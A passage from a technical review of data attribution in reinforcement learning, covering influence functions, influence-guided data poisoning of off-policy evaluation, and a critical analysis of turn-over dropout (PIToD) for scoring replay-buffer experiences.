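Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ items, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one item, $z$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and refit. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, so the gradient at that point is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

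This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ the result is

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Removing an item is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$. Solving for the derivative and applying the chain rule to a target $f$, such as a value estimate, gives

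$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The item gradient on the right measures how $z$ pulls on the fitted parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is large in directions that the rest of the data constrain only weakly. The target gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the result. After computing $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once, we can score each item using only its gradient and a dot product.

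The four weighted returns 10, 2, 2 and 2 have an average of 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 changes this average by $(4-10)/4=-1.5$, but the true change is $-2$. The approximation divides by $N$ where the exact formula divides by $N-1$, so the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Zhu and Cangelosi list the usual assumptions: the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and training has reached the minimum, so that $H$ has an inverse. The data change must also be small enough that its effect is approximately linear. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) drops the requirement that the parameters minimise a loss, provided they solve a smooth set of equations with one term per data item.

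Linear fitted Q-evaluation meets this weaker condition, even though its equations, $C\beta=b$, are not the gradient of a loss. Differentiating them gives a first-order removal effect of $-\delta_jC^{-1}\psi_j$, which is the exact formula without its denominator. In the example where state A leads to state B and B has two recorded endings, removing the ending with a reward of 1 lowers A's value by 0.45. The first-order formula gives a fall of only 0.225, because removing half the evidence about B is not a small change. With 100 recorded endings, the two results would differ by about 1%.

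### Adding up many small changes

First-order effects add, which makes it easy to search for influential groups. Broderick and colleagues approximate the effect of dropping a set of data points by summing their individual scores, so the most influential set of a given size, under this approximation, is the one with the most extreme scores. A single rerun without that set measures the true change. A large change proves that the result is fragile, but a small one proves little because dropping a different set might have changed the result more.

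In several published economics studies, Broderick and colleagues reversed the sign or significance of a result by removing less than 1% of the data. In a Mexican trial of small loans, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profits. This can happen without gross outliers or a wrong model, and more data do not necessarily prevent it. Each point's influence shrinks as the dataset grows, but 1% of the data then contains more points, so their joint effect need not shrink.

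### Altering a few percent of the states

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied first-order influence to off-policy evaluation in *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods*. They altered records, whereas Gottesman and colleagues had removed them. Their hypothetical attacker knows the data, the policy under evaluation and the estimator, and wants to make a bad policy look good or a good one look bad.

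The attacker chooses alterations that move the value estimate as far as possible, within limits on the size of each alteration and the share of transitions altered. The problem has two levels because the analyst then refits the model to the altered data, so judging any choice of alterations requires a new fit. An exact solution would have to consider every possible subset of transitions.

The first-order approximation removes the refitting. If $x_i$ holds the state features of record $i$ and $d_i$ is the alteration, then

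$$\hat v_{\text{altered}}-\hat v\approx\sum_i I_i^\top d_i,\qquad I_i=\frac{\partial\hat v}{\partial x_i}-\Big(\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\frac{\partial\hat v}{\partial\theta}.$$

Here $L$ is the total loss and $H$ is its Hessian. The first term of $I_i$ is the record's direct effect on the estimate, and the second is its effect through the refitted parameters. Because the sum has a separate term for each record, the attacker can plan each alteration separately. The algorithm picks the records with the largest scores, shifts each one in its most damaging direction, and shortens the shift if the full step does not increase the error. A better attack may exist, so the damage the algorithm achieves is a lower bound on the worst case.

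The parameters include those of the behaviour policy, which Lobo and colleagues estimated from the same data. The scores therefore include the changes in other trajectories' weights that the closed-form removal formulas leave out.

They tested five estimators. Bellman residual minimisation fits a Q-function by making its temporal-difference errors small. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward by the actions that led to it. Weighted importance sampling and a consistent weighted per-decision version both divide by the sum of the weights. The weighted doubly robust estimator combines a Q-function with importance weights. All the data came from simulators of tumour growth, HIV treatment, a gridworld, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and driving a car up a hill (Mountain Car). The Q-functions were linear because influence calculations for nonlinear ones took too much computation.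 For Cartpole and Mountain Car, their inputs came from the second-to-last layer of a trained deep network.

Lobo and colleagues report that altering 3 to 5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% in the HIV domain and more than 100% in Mountain Car. These percentages are relative to the original estimate, so an error of 340% means that the estimate moved by 3.4 times its own size. Their detailed results, as 95% confidence intervals for the percentage error over ten runs, vary widely between estimators:

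| Domain | Bellman residual | Weighted | Per-decision | Consistent weighted per-decision | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | under 0.1 | over 4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | under 0.1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | under 0.1 |

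(The caption in the paper gives the altered share as 1.0, which as a fraction would mean every transition. A separate HIV test at 5% gave a similar error for Bellman residual minimisation, 334%.)

The two estimators that divide by the sum of the weights were usually the most robust. Lobo and colleagues suggest that this division limits the importance of any one data point. The weighted importance sampling estimate is a weighted average of recorded returns. Altering states doesn't change those returns, so the estimate stays within their range as long as at least one weight is nonzero.

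The ranking reversed on Mountain Car. This may be because an importance weight is a product over a whole trajectory, here 150 steps long, so a single altered state can bring it close to zero if the policy would no longer choose the recorded action there. Altering 5% of the states changes about seven in each trajectory. If all the weights vanish, the estimate may fall to zero, an error of 100%. Lobo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the reversal shows that no estimator in the set is safe on every dataset.

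The alterations were also fairly large, up to half of $\sigma$ in these tests, where $\sigma$ is the typical distance between two states in the dataset. A change of that size would move a patient's record halfway towards another typical patient's, which is a bigger error than slightly misreading a gauge.

### Fragility without an influential transition

The HIV dataset had 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, so 5% of it is 2,500 transitions. A 340% error spread over 2,500 altered transitions averages about 0.14% each, far below the 5% at which Gottesman and colleagues would flag a transition for review. The comparison is loose, because Gottesman and colleagues removed transitions and Lobo and colleagues altered them, but it illustrates how a dataset could pass a check of single transitions and still be vulnerable to changes in many at once.

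A comparison with simpler attacks supports this reading. In one attack, Lobo and colleagues chose the transitions at random but used the influence scores to decide how to alter each one. In the HIV and cancer domains, this did almost as much damage as altering the most influential transitions. They suggest this is probably because all the transitions had similar scores. When they also chose the alterations at random, the estimate barely changed.

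The damage in those two domains therefore came mainly from coordination. If 2,500 alterations can each move an estimate by 0.1%, together they move it by 250% when they all act in the same direction. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically move it by about 5%, so random recording errors are much less dangerous than an attack. Errors with a common cause, such as a miscalibrated instrument, may fall in between, because they don't cancel but aren't chosen to move the estimate.

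Standard outlier detection did little to identify the altered records when Lobo and colleagues attacked the weighted doubly robust estimator. One detector flagged every altered record in the cancer and gridworld data, but also flagged 26% and 90% of the unaltered ones, respectively. Another flagged no more than 8% of the altered records in any of the three domains tested.

### Why a deep Q-function has no fixed optimum

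Bellman residual minimisation suits the influence function because it has a fixed loss. It adjusts the prediction and the target together to reduce the gap between them. The critic in a deep actor-critic agent instead treats the target as a constant during each update, then changes it. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, describe this kind of learning as a sequence of problems,

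$$\theta^{t+1}\approx\arg\min_w J(\theta^t,w),$$

where $\theta^t$ sets the targets and $w$ makes the predictions. Each solution becomes the source of the next targets, so the function being minimised changes at every iteration. They cite a proof that no single loss has the temporal-difference update as its gradient.

The process may still settle at a point $\theta^*$ where $\nabla_wJ(\theta^*,\theta^*)=0$. Broderick and colleagues allow equations of this kind, so an influence function can exist there. But the derivative must include the effect of the parameters on the targets. The ordinary Hessian of the regression loss holds the targets fixed, so using it would give the wrong answer. In the example of A and B, it would give B's ending no influence on A, because B's ending affects A only through A's target.

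Convergence is not guaranteed either. Asadi and colleagues work through a classic example with two states, no rewards and one parameter, $\theta$, which gives the first state a value of $\theta$ and the second a value of $2\theta$. The correct answer is $\theta=0$. If training updates only the first state, whose successor is the second, each exact fit multiplies $\theta$ by $2\gamma$. With a discount of 0.9, this factor is 1.8, so any nonzero starting value grows without limit and there is no fitted solution to differentiate around.

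They add that such divergence is rare in practice. Hu and colleagues point out that influence functions assume parameters that minimise a loss over a fixed dataset. Even a deep agent that learns well violates these assumptions, because its policy keeps changing the targets, new transitions keep entering the buffer, and training usually stops after a set number of steps. If the gradient is not zero when training stops, the first step of the derivation fails.

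### Reliability in deep networks

The method has problems with deep networks even in supervised learning, where the targets are fixed. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) states that deep networks' Hessians are not invertible, so the classical formula is undefined. The usual fix is to replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that the results are sensitive to the amount of damping, which is hard to choose without knowing the right answer. They also cite evidence that influence functions in deep networks approximate a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining.

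Deng and colleagues report another weakness, which is that items a model already predicts confidently receive low scores because their gradients are small. The only successful transition in a buffer would therefore lose its first-order influence on the critic once the agent had learned it, just as it loses its replay priority.

Zhu and Cangelosi tested influence predictions against the results of retraining image classifiers on 100 random halves of the training data. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.43 and 0.50 on four datasets. Yet when they ranked handwritten digits by each image's influence on its own loss, 16 of the top 20 were mislabelled or ambiguous. Such scores can help in deciding which records to inspect, but they are weak evidence of how much any one record matters.

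Some of the disagreement is unrelated to deep networks. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a convex classifier, for which they could compute accurate answers. The influence-function ranking became less accurate as the change in an item's weight grew. It was also almost uncorrelated with a ranking of items by the effect of one extra gradient step on each. For an agent still in training, the effect of the next step may be more relevant, and the inverse Hessian does not measure it.

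Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, show that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which traces a small change in the data through every training step. Their argument does not require a convex loss, so it helps explain why the scores can be useful in networks that break the textbook assumptions. For a bootstrapped agent, the tracing would also have to include each change's effect on later targets. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that influence functions could be adapted to the experiences in a replay buffer, but they cite no study that has done it.

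## How turn-over dropout estimates influence without retraining

Before training starts, turn-over dropout assigns each training item a part of the network that will not learn from it. A single training run then produces one part that learned from the item and another that did not, and comparing the two gives an estimate of the item's influence. Unlike influence functions, the method does not need training to reach the minimum of a fixed loss. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) introduced it for supervised learning in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, and Hiraoka and colleagues adapted it to agents with a replay buffer.

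### A fixed mask for every item

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, switches off a random selection of a network's units at every update, so only the remaining units produce the output and learn from it. The selection normally changes each time, but turn-over dropout gives each training item $z_i$ a fixed selection, the mask $m_i$, and uses it whenever that item comes up in training. The dropout rate is 0.5, so each item trains about half of the units. The flipped mask, $w_i$, keeps the other half, which never receives a gradient from $z_i$.

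Because masks differ between items, the half that never trains on $z_i$ still learns from the rest of the data. Kobayashi and colleagues use it as a stand-in for a model trained without $z_i$, and they use the half that $m_i$ keeps as a stand-in for a model trained with it. The estimated influence of $z_i$ on the loss for some example $z$ is

$$L(f_{w_i},z)-L(f_{m_i},z),$$

where $f_{w_i}$ and $f_{m_i}$ are the same trained network under the two masks. As with leave-one-out influence on a loss, a positive score means that the item helped.

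Each score takes two forward passes, one per mask, and needs no gradients. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated the influence of 10,000 training items on one prediction of BERT, an early language model, in 35 seconds. Other researchers had reported that influence functions took 10 minutes on the same dataset and type of graphics card.

Storing a mask for every item would take a lot of space, so the program keeps a fixed random seed and regenerates each mask when needed. The space used for masks therefore does not grow with the dataset.

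### What the masks cost a supervised model

Training each item on only half of a network can make the network worse. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the accuracy of two kinds of classifier with and without turn-over dropout:

| Model | Training items | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with adapters, judging film reviews | 5,000 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| BERT with adapters, judging film reviews | 20,000 | 90.5% | 90.2% |
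| VGGNet, classifying photographs | 50,000 | 92.0% | 86.2% |

Adding ordinary dropout to VGGNet brought its accuracy back up to 91.3%.

Adapters are small trainable modules inside a model whose original weights stay frozen. They suit the method well because masking the adapters and the output layer covers every trainable weight. Training became unstable when Kobayashi and colleagues masked all the layers of VGGNet, or of BERT without adapters. They therefore masked VGGNet only after its eleventh layer. Every item trains the unmasked layers, and the flipped half uses those layers too, so it is no longer free of the item's influence. They call this arrangement leaky, but assumed that the leak was small, reasoning that the early layers of image networks mostly learn general features.

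Several results suggest that the two halves differ as intended. On BERT's training items, the loss of the flipped half stayed close to the loss on unseen test items, as it should if that half had never learned the training items. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) gave random labels to 20,000 images of handwritten digits. A network can learn a random label only by memorising it, and these images had higher estimated influence on their own loss than correctly labelled ones.

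Kobayashi and colleagues also removed the 1% of film reviews with the most harmful scores and retrained BERT. Its average accuracy on electronics reviews rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, whereas removing a random 1% gave 76.8%. Each average comes from only four runs. None of these experiments compares an item's score with the effect of retraining without that item.

Such a comparison would matter because the two halves differ in more than whether they were trained on $z_i$. They start from different random weights, and each other item trains a different share of each half. The halves could therefore have different losses on an example even if $z_i had no effect on it. An item's influence on its own loss should be the easiest to detect because its direct effect is largest there, but its influence on other examples may be too small to distinguish from the noise. Averaging over several training runs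 with new masks reduces the problem. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged ten models in one of their experiments, which takes about ten times as much computation.

### Masks in an actor-critic agent

Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) first applied the method to replay buffers in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* They gave every transition its own mask, generated with the transition's number as the random seed. To limit the loss of performance, they kept 90% of the units in each mask, which left 10% for the flipped mask. They withdrew the paper in May 2023 after finding an error that affected its main results.

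The later method, Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD), returns to masks that keep half of the network. Hiraoka and colleagues describe it first for deep deterministic policy gradient. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy chooses an action with the whole network switched on. The agent stores the resulting transition together with an identifying number, $i$.
2. The agent draws a batch from the buffer and looks up the mask of each transition in it.
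3. The critic takes a gradient step to reduce
$$\big(r+\gamma Q_{\bar\phi,m_i}(s',a')-Q_{\phi,m_i}(s,a)\big)^2,\qquad a'\sim\pi_{\theta,m_i}(\cdot|s').$$
4. The actor takes a gradient step to increase $Q_{\phi,m_i}(s,a)$, where $a\sim\pi_{\theta,m_i}(\cdot|s)$.

The same mask applies to the critic's prediction, the target network and the policy that supplies the next action. Each transition therefore trains only its own half of each network, towards a target computed with that same half.

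At regular intervals, the program applies each flipped mask and estimates the transition's influence as

$$L(Q_{\phi,w_i},\pi_{\theta,w_i})-L(Q_\phi,\pi_\theta).$$

The measure $L$ can be any quantity computed from a policy and a Q-function, because the method never differentiates it. A few forward passes are enough to compute a loss, but to measure the return, the agent has to play new episodes under each flipped mask.

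The second term in this formula comes from the whole network, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues used the masked half. A whole network may perform better than half of one whatever data it learned from, and that advantage would appear as influence in the formula. The masked half is closer in size to the flipped half, but it has learned more from the item than an ordinary network would. Kobayashi and colleagues tried both and found no large difference. Hiraoka and colleagues allow either, but recommend the masked half because it makes an experience's influence stand out.

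### The working version: groups and blocks

For their experiments, Hiraoka and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in each target, to counter overestimation. The target with masks is

$$y_i=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{k=1,2}Q_{\bar\phi_k,m_i}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_{\theta,m_i}(a'|s')\Big),$$

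where $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward for randomness.

In preliminary tests, a single transition had a negligible influence on performance. This is plausible because, with a batch size of 256 and four updates per new transition, the agent draws each transition about a thousand times on average, but always alongside many similar ones. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore gave each group of 5,000 consecutive transitions a shared mask. Their longest experiments recorded 1.5 million transitions, giving 300 groups.

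Each group of this kind contains transitions from one period of training, so it mixes falls with successful steps. The agent acts randomly for the first 5,000 transitions, so the first group's score probably reflects the value of that initial exploration. The agent also samples uniformly from a growing buffer, so it draws the earliest transitions several thousand times and the latest hardly at all. An old group may therefore score highly partly because the agent has trained on it more.

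Masking individual units degraded learning. In the working version, the policy and each critic consist of 20 small networks, or blocks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, and a mask switches whole blocks on or off. Layer normalisation also rescales each layer's activations to a standard average and spread. In Hiraoka and colleagues' comparison, this design earned higher returns than versions without the blocks, the normalisation or both in all four simulated robot tasks. The comparison included no agent without masks, so it does not measure how masking affects returns, but the researchers acknowledge that a dropout rate of 0.5 often makes learning worse.

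Separate blocks also remove the kind of leak that Kobayashi and colleagues accepted in VGGNet, because no layer is common to all the blocks. But 20 blocks allow only about a million different masks. Among 300 groups, the chance that any two have the same mask is about 4%. With a million single transitions, many would share a mask, and the method could not estimate their influences separately.

The two halves are also not always equal in size. An independent coin toss determines whether a mask keeps each block, so about one mask in 24 splits the blocks 15 to 5 or more unevenly. If the flipped mask keeps only five blocks, the agent may do badly under it simply because the network is small.

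Finally, the masks change the agent, so Hiraoka and colleagues warn that PIToD may not be suitable for estimating how experiences influenced the original algorithm. Researchers cannot use PIToD to find out why an agent already trained without masks fails, and an agent trained with masks may fail for other reasons.

### How a group reaches its own flipped half

Hiraoka and colleagues offer a proof that the gradients associated with an experience do not affect its flipped half. The proof is sound for direct gradients, because a block that is switched off contributes nothing to the output and the update from that experience therefore does not change it.

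An experience can also influence the network through updates on other experiences. Bootstrapped targets, unlike labels in supervised learning, change as the network learns, because the network produces them. If group $i$ has changed the blocks that produce a target for group $j$, training on group $j$ passes that change on to every block it updates, including blocks in the flipped half of $i$.

Masks with a dropout rate of 0.5 overlap enough for this to happen routinely. The chance that two groups both train a given block is one in four. Of the 20 blocks, a typical pair of groups therefore has five that both train, five that only $i$ trains, five that only $j$ trains and five that neither trains. (Hiraoka and colleagues give the expected overlap as 50%, because they also count the blocks that both masks switch off.)

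Suppose group $i$ contains a faulty record that gives state B a value of 10, and no other group has recorded anything from B. Group $j$ contains a transition from state A to B with a reward of 0. For simplicity, assume that each block is a table of values that start at 0, the network averages the blocks that are switched on, and the discount is 0.9. Group $i$ trains its ten blocks to value B at 10. Five of those blocks are among the ten that produce the targets for group $j$. The other five still value B at 0, so the average is 5. The target for A is then $0.9\times5=4.5$, and all ten blocks of group $j$ learn it.

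| Blocks | Value of B | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained by both groups | 10 | 4.5 |
| Five trained by $i$ only | 10 | 0 |
| Five trained by $j$ only | 0 | 4.5 |
| Five trained by neither | 0 | 0 |

The flipped half of $i$, the ten blocks in the last two rows, gives B a value of 0 and A a value of 2.25. The whole network gives B a value of 5 and A a value of 2.25. Without group $i$, both values would be 0. PIToD would therefore correctly estimate that removing group $i$ lowers the value of B by 5, but it would estimate no change at A, whose value would actually fall by 2.25. In this example, the method captures all of the group's direct effect and none of the effect that spreads by bootstrapping. Real blocks generalise between states and learn from hundreds of groups, so the size of the error would vary.

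Masking the targets does not help in the typical case. The average value of B is 5 both in the ten blocks that group $j$ uses and in the whole network. The mask keeps the influence of $i$ out of $j$'s target only when the two groups share no blocks.

A group's records can also affect its flipped half through predictions, and this happens in supervised learning too. The active blocks produce each prediction together, so the error that trains one block depends on what the others have learned. Suppose the records of B in group $i$ end the episode with a reward of 10, while those in group $j$ end it with a reward of 0. Training on group $j$ adjusts its ten blocks until their average is 0. Five of them also learn a high value from group $i$, so the other five have to go below zero to compensate. With small gradient steps, training settles with the flipped half of $i$ valuing B at about -3.3 and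 the whole network valuing it at 3.3. The estimated effect of removing group $i$ is a fall of 6.7, twice the true fall of 3.3. The flipped half is therefore unaffected only by direct gradients from its item, although Kobayashi and colleagues describe it as "not at all affected".

### The assumption that rules the leak out

To deal with the targets, the proof assumes that the half of the network trained on an experience is "dominantly influenced" by that experience. Formally, the assumption is that this half can be replaced with a copy whose gradient from every other experience is zero. The targets for group $j$ would then come from blocks that had learned only from group $j$, so they would carry no information about group $i$.

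The assumption is hard to satisfy because it has to hold for all groups at once. If groups $i$ and $j$ share five blocks, those blocks would have to learn only from $i$ and only from $j$, which is possible only if they learn nothing. Two random masks have no block in common with a probability of $(3/4)^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so on average, each of 300 groups has no overlap with only about one other. Each block learns from about 150 groups, so no single group is likely to dominate it.

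Giving every group its own blocks would satisfy the assumption but defeat the purpose of the method. Twenty blocks could serve at most 20 groups, and each block would learn from only one group. The flipped half can stand in for a complete agent only because its blocks have learned from many groups, which the assumption rules out.

The published proof applies the assumption only to the targets. Even if the assumption held, the prediction in the critic's squared error would still come from shared blocks, so an experience's influence could still pass through that prediction.

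Overlap between masks causes a further problem, which Hiraoka and colleagues list among the method's limitations. Flipping one group's mask also switches off part of what the network learned from other groups. If two groups had identical masks, flipping would remove both groups' influence completely, and it would be impossible to tell from the scores which group was responsible. Partial overlap is common. Among masks that keep exactly ten blocks, about one pair in 11 shares seven or more, so flipping one group's mask removes at least 70% of the blocks that trained on the other. Hiraoka and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 0.5 because it minimises the expected overlap as they define it, and they leave a more reliable way of separating experiences to future work.

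### The whole policy collects the data

Better masks could reduce the leaks inside the network, but a group would still influence its flipped half through the data the agent collects. The policy that gathers new transitions uses all 20 blocks, including those that trained on the group, so the group helps shape the later data. Hu and colleagues note this effect in online learning generally.

Suppose an early group contains a simulated robot's first few successful hops. The policy learns from them, so the later groups contain mostly hopping. The early group's flipped half of the network never trains on the first hops, but it learns to hop from the later records. If it hops about as well as the whole network, the early group gets a score near zero, even though an agent trained entirely without those first hops might have discovered hopping much later, or never.

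Even with perfect masks, PIToD would estimate the effect of fixed-data removal, which in Rege's bandit can have the opposite sign to the effect of re-collection removal. The gap between the two effects depends on a group's age. The effects are the same for the newest group, which has had no time to change what the agent records, but the oldest group may have influenced almost everything in the buffer. Comparing old and new groups therefore mixes differences in their usefulness with differences in how much of their effect PIToD leaves out.

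The flipped half also never controls the agent alone during learning, so it faces a milder form of the passive-learning problem that Ostrovski and colleagues found. If only one half makes a mistake, the agent may never act on it, so no new data correct it. Although its blocks are part of the acting policy, the flipped half may still earn a lower return than an agent trained without the group and acting for itself. Every flipped half has this disadvantage, so the ranking of the groups may be more reliable than the size of any one score.

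## What the turn-over dropout experiments show

Hiraoka and colleagues checked the sign of each transition's influence on its own training loss, timed the method, and used it to repair agents that had learned badly. They also planted transitions with false rewards in the buffer and examined how the method scored them. They did not retrain agents without particular groups of transitions and compare the results, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the leaks between masks distort the scores.

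Most of the experiments used four simulated robots that learn to move forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. Training lasted 625,000 steps for Hopper and 1.5 million for the others, which gives 125 and 300 groups of 5,000 transitions. (The figures are those of the paper's October 2024 version, which preceded its publication in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2025.)

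### Self-influence

Self-influence is the effect of a transition on how well the network does on that same transition. For the Q-function, Hiraoka and colleagues define it as

$$\ell_i(Q_{\phi,w_i})-\ell_i(Q_{\phi,m_i}),\qquad \ell_i(Q)=\big(r+\gamma Q_{\bar\phi,m_i}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2.$$

This is the squared temporal-difference error of the flipped half minus that of the masked half. Training on the transition reduces the masked half's error, so the difference should be positive.

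For the policy, the self-influence is

$$Q_{\phi,m_i}(s,a_w)-Q_{\phi,m_i}(s,a_m),$$

where the flipped half of the policy chooses $a_w$ and the masked half chooses $a_m$. Training moves the masked half towards actions with a high Q-value, so this difference should be negative.

Hiraoka and colleagues count a score as correct if it has the expected sign, and compare the share of correct scores with the 0.5 expected from guessing. For the Q-function, the share was above 0.9 in all four tasks. For the policy, it was above 0.7 in Hopper, above 0.8 in Walker2d and Ant, and above 0.9 in Humanoid.

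These results suggest that the two halves of the network differ in the expected direction, but a transition's influence is easiest to detect in its own loss. A correct sign there does not show that the size of the score is right, or that the method can detect the transition's effect on the return. Each mask is also shared by a group, so one half trained on the transition and the other 4,999 transitions in its group, many of them probably from similar states. Even a correct score therefore cannot be attributed to the single transition.

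The comparison with guessing also makes the Q-function's results look better than they are, because the target for both halves is computed from the masked half. Suppose a transition has a reward of 1, and the masked half values the next state at 100 and the flipped half values it at 110. If each half is consistent with its own estimates, then at a discount of 0.99 they value the recorded action at 100 and 109.9. The target is 100, so the masked half has no error and the flipped half has a squared error of about 98. The self-influence is therefore positive even if neither half trained on this transition.

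A simple control would be to apply the same formula to transitions from new episodes, which no part of the network was trained on, but Hiraoka and colleagues do not report one. If the expected sign appeared in 80% of those transitions, 80% would be the baseline for comparison.

### Old transitions and primacy bias

As training went on, the highest self-influence on the Q-function became concentrated in the oldest transitions. Hiraoka and colleagues connect this with primacy bias, the tendency of a deep reinforcement learning agent to overfit its earliest experiences, which Nikishin and colleagues described in 2022. They saw no such clear pattern for the policy and suggest that policy updates may be less prone to overfitting old data.

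Another explanation is that the agent replays old transitions more often. By the end of a 1.5-million-step run, it has replayed each transition in the first groups about 5,800 times, but one recorded halfway through only about 700 times. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy trains on batches from the same buffer and does not show the same pattern.

Self-influence is a difference, so it can be large either because the masked half fits a transition unusually well or because the flipped half fits it unusually badly. Only the first would be overfitting. Hiraoka and colleagues use a self-influence of $2\times10^8$ as an example to explain how to read their chart. A squared error of that size means a Q-value that is wrong by about 14,000, yet at a discount of 0.99, even a reward of 10 at every step adds up to only 1,000. If real scores are anywhere near the example, the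 flipped half's estimates for old transitions are far off, and almost any comparison would give the expected sign.

Plotting the two errors separately would distinguish these cases. Another way is to compare the masked half's error on old transitions with its error on new episodes that start from similar states, since an overfitted network has a much lower error on the data it has memorised.

### The cost of one training run

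In Humanoid, PIToD took about $1.4\times10^5$ seconds, or 39 hours, to train the agent and score its experiences. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that leave-one-out retraining would have taken more than $4\times10^7$ seconds, or about 460 days. They multiplied the average time of one PIToD iteration by the 450 million iterations that retraining would need. To make the comparison fair, they assumed one retraining for each group of 5,000 transitions.

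The saving is therefore almost exactly what one would expect from replacing 300 training runs with one. Scoring adds little to the total, even though scoring every group after every 5,000 steps produces about 45,000 group scores over the run. Each score needs only forward passes, and the measured total still grew roughly in proportion to the length of training.

Retraining a separate agent to test every group was impractical, but testing a few groups this way was feasible. The estimate implies about 0.09 seconds per iteration, so a Hopper run of 625,000 iterations would take about 15 hours at the same speed. Retraining ten agents, each without a different group, and one baseline on the complete buffer would take about a week on one machine. The ten omitted groups could include those with the highest and lowest scores and some chosen at random. Repeating the baseline with different random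 draws would show how much two agents differ by chance.

Even this small comparison would be a better measure of accuracy than the self-influence test, because it could check the method's predictions of the return. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison for a different method. It holds the recorded rollouts fixed, retrains without individual items, and finds a strong correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

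### Repairing an agent by switching off a group

Hiraoka and colleagues also used the scores to improve agents that had learned badly. Every 50,000 iterations, they applied this procedure to the policy:

1. Switch on the flipped half of each group in turn, let it act in the environment, and measure its return.
2. Select the half whose return exceeds that of the whole network by the largest amount. If none does better, make no repair.
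3. Evaluate the selected half as the repaired policy.

Selecting a half in this way is meant to remove the influence of the most harmful group without retraining. The published algorithm then resumes training with the whole network and the complete buffer, so the repair improves the policy at that moment but does not change what the agent learns later.

The repair of the Q-function works in the same way, except that it selects the half with the smallest error in its value estimates. Hiraoka and colleagues call this error the Q-estimation bias and define it as

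$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\frac{|Q(s_t,a_t)-G_t|}{|G_t|}\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return that the agent actually went on to receive from step $t$. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. As printed, it adds up the relative errors over an episode instead of averaging them, so its meaning depends on the length of the episode. A value of 30 would be an average error of 3% over 1,000 steps or 30% over 100.

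The experiments used ten trained agents for each task. The reported results cover repairs to the two worst agents, chosen separately for return and for value error. In Hopper, the average return of the two worst agents rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Returns also improved clearly in Walker2d. In Humanoid, the average value error of the two worst Q-functions fell from about 30 to about 20 late in training, and value error also fell clearly in Ant.

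The repair also worked on two variants of the agent. One was based on DroQ, which adds a small amount of ordinary dropout to the Q-function. Repair improved its policies most in Hopper and its Q-functions most in Humanoid. The other variant reset all the weights every 100,000 steps, a known remedy for primacy bias. Repair raised its returns in all four tasks but reduced its value error only in Ant and Walker2d, and only in the first ten epochs (50,000 steps).

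Some of the experiences that lowered the return involved stumbling or falling, and Hiraoka and colleagues provide a video of an example in Hopper. In the DroQ variant, some involved wobbly movements. These examples make the scores more believable, but early groups probably contain many falls whether or not they are harmful, so one would need to know how often similar movements appear in helpful and neutral groups. The experiences that worsened the value estimates tended to be old, as in the self-influence results.

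Measuring returns took up to 3 million additional environment steps, twice as many as the longest training runs used. Those steps would be enough to train two more Humanoid agents from scratch and keep the best of the three. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that the extra steps could be a serious obstacle with a real robot or a slow simulator, and they propose looking for a measure that does not need them. They do not compare the repair with using the same number of steps for more training.

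### Choosing the best of many sub-networks

The masks might account for little of Hopper's improvement from 1,000 to over 3,000. By the end of a Hopper run, the procedure can choose among 125 flipped halves, each a random selection from the same 20 blocks. Some halves will perform better than others for reasons unrelated to any group of transitions. If their returns varied independently with a standard deviation of 500, the best of 125 would typically be about 1,300 above the average.

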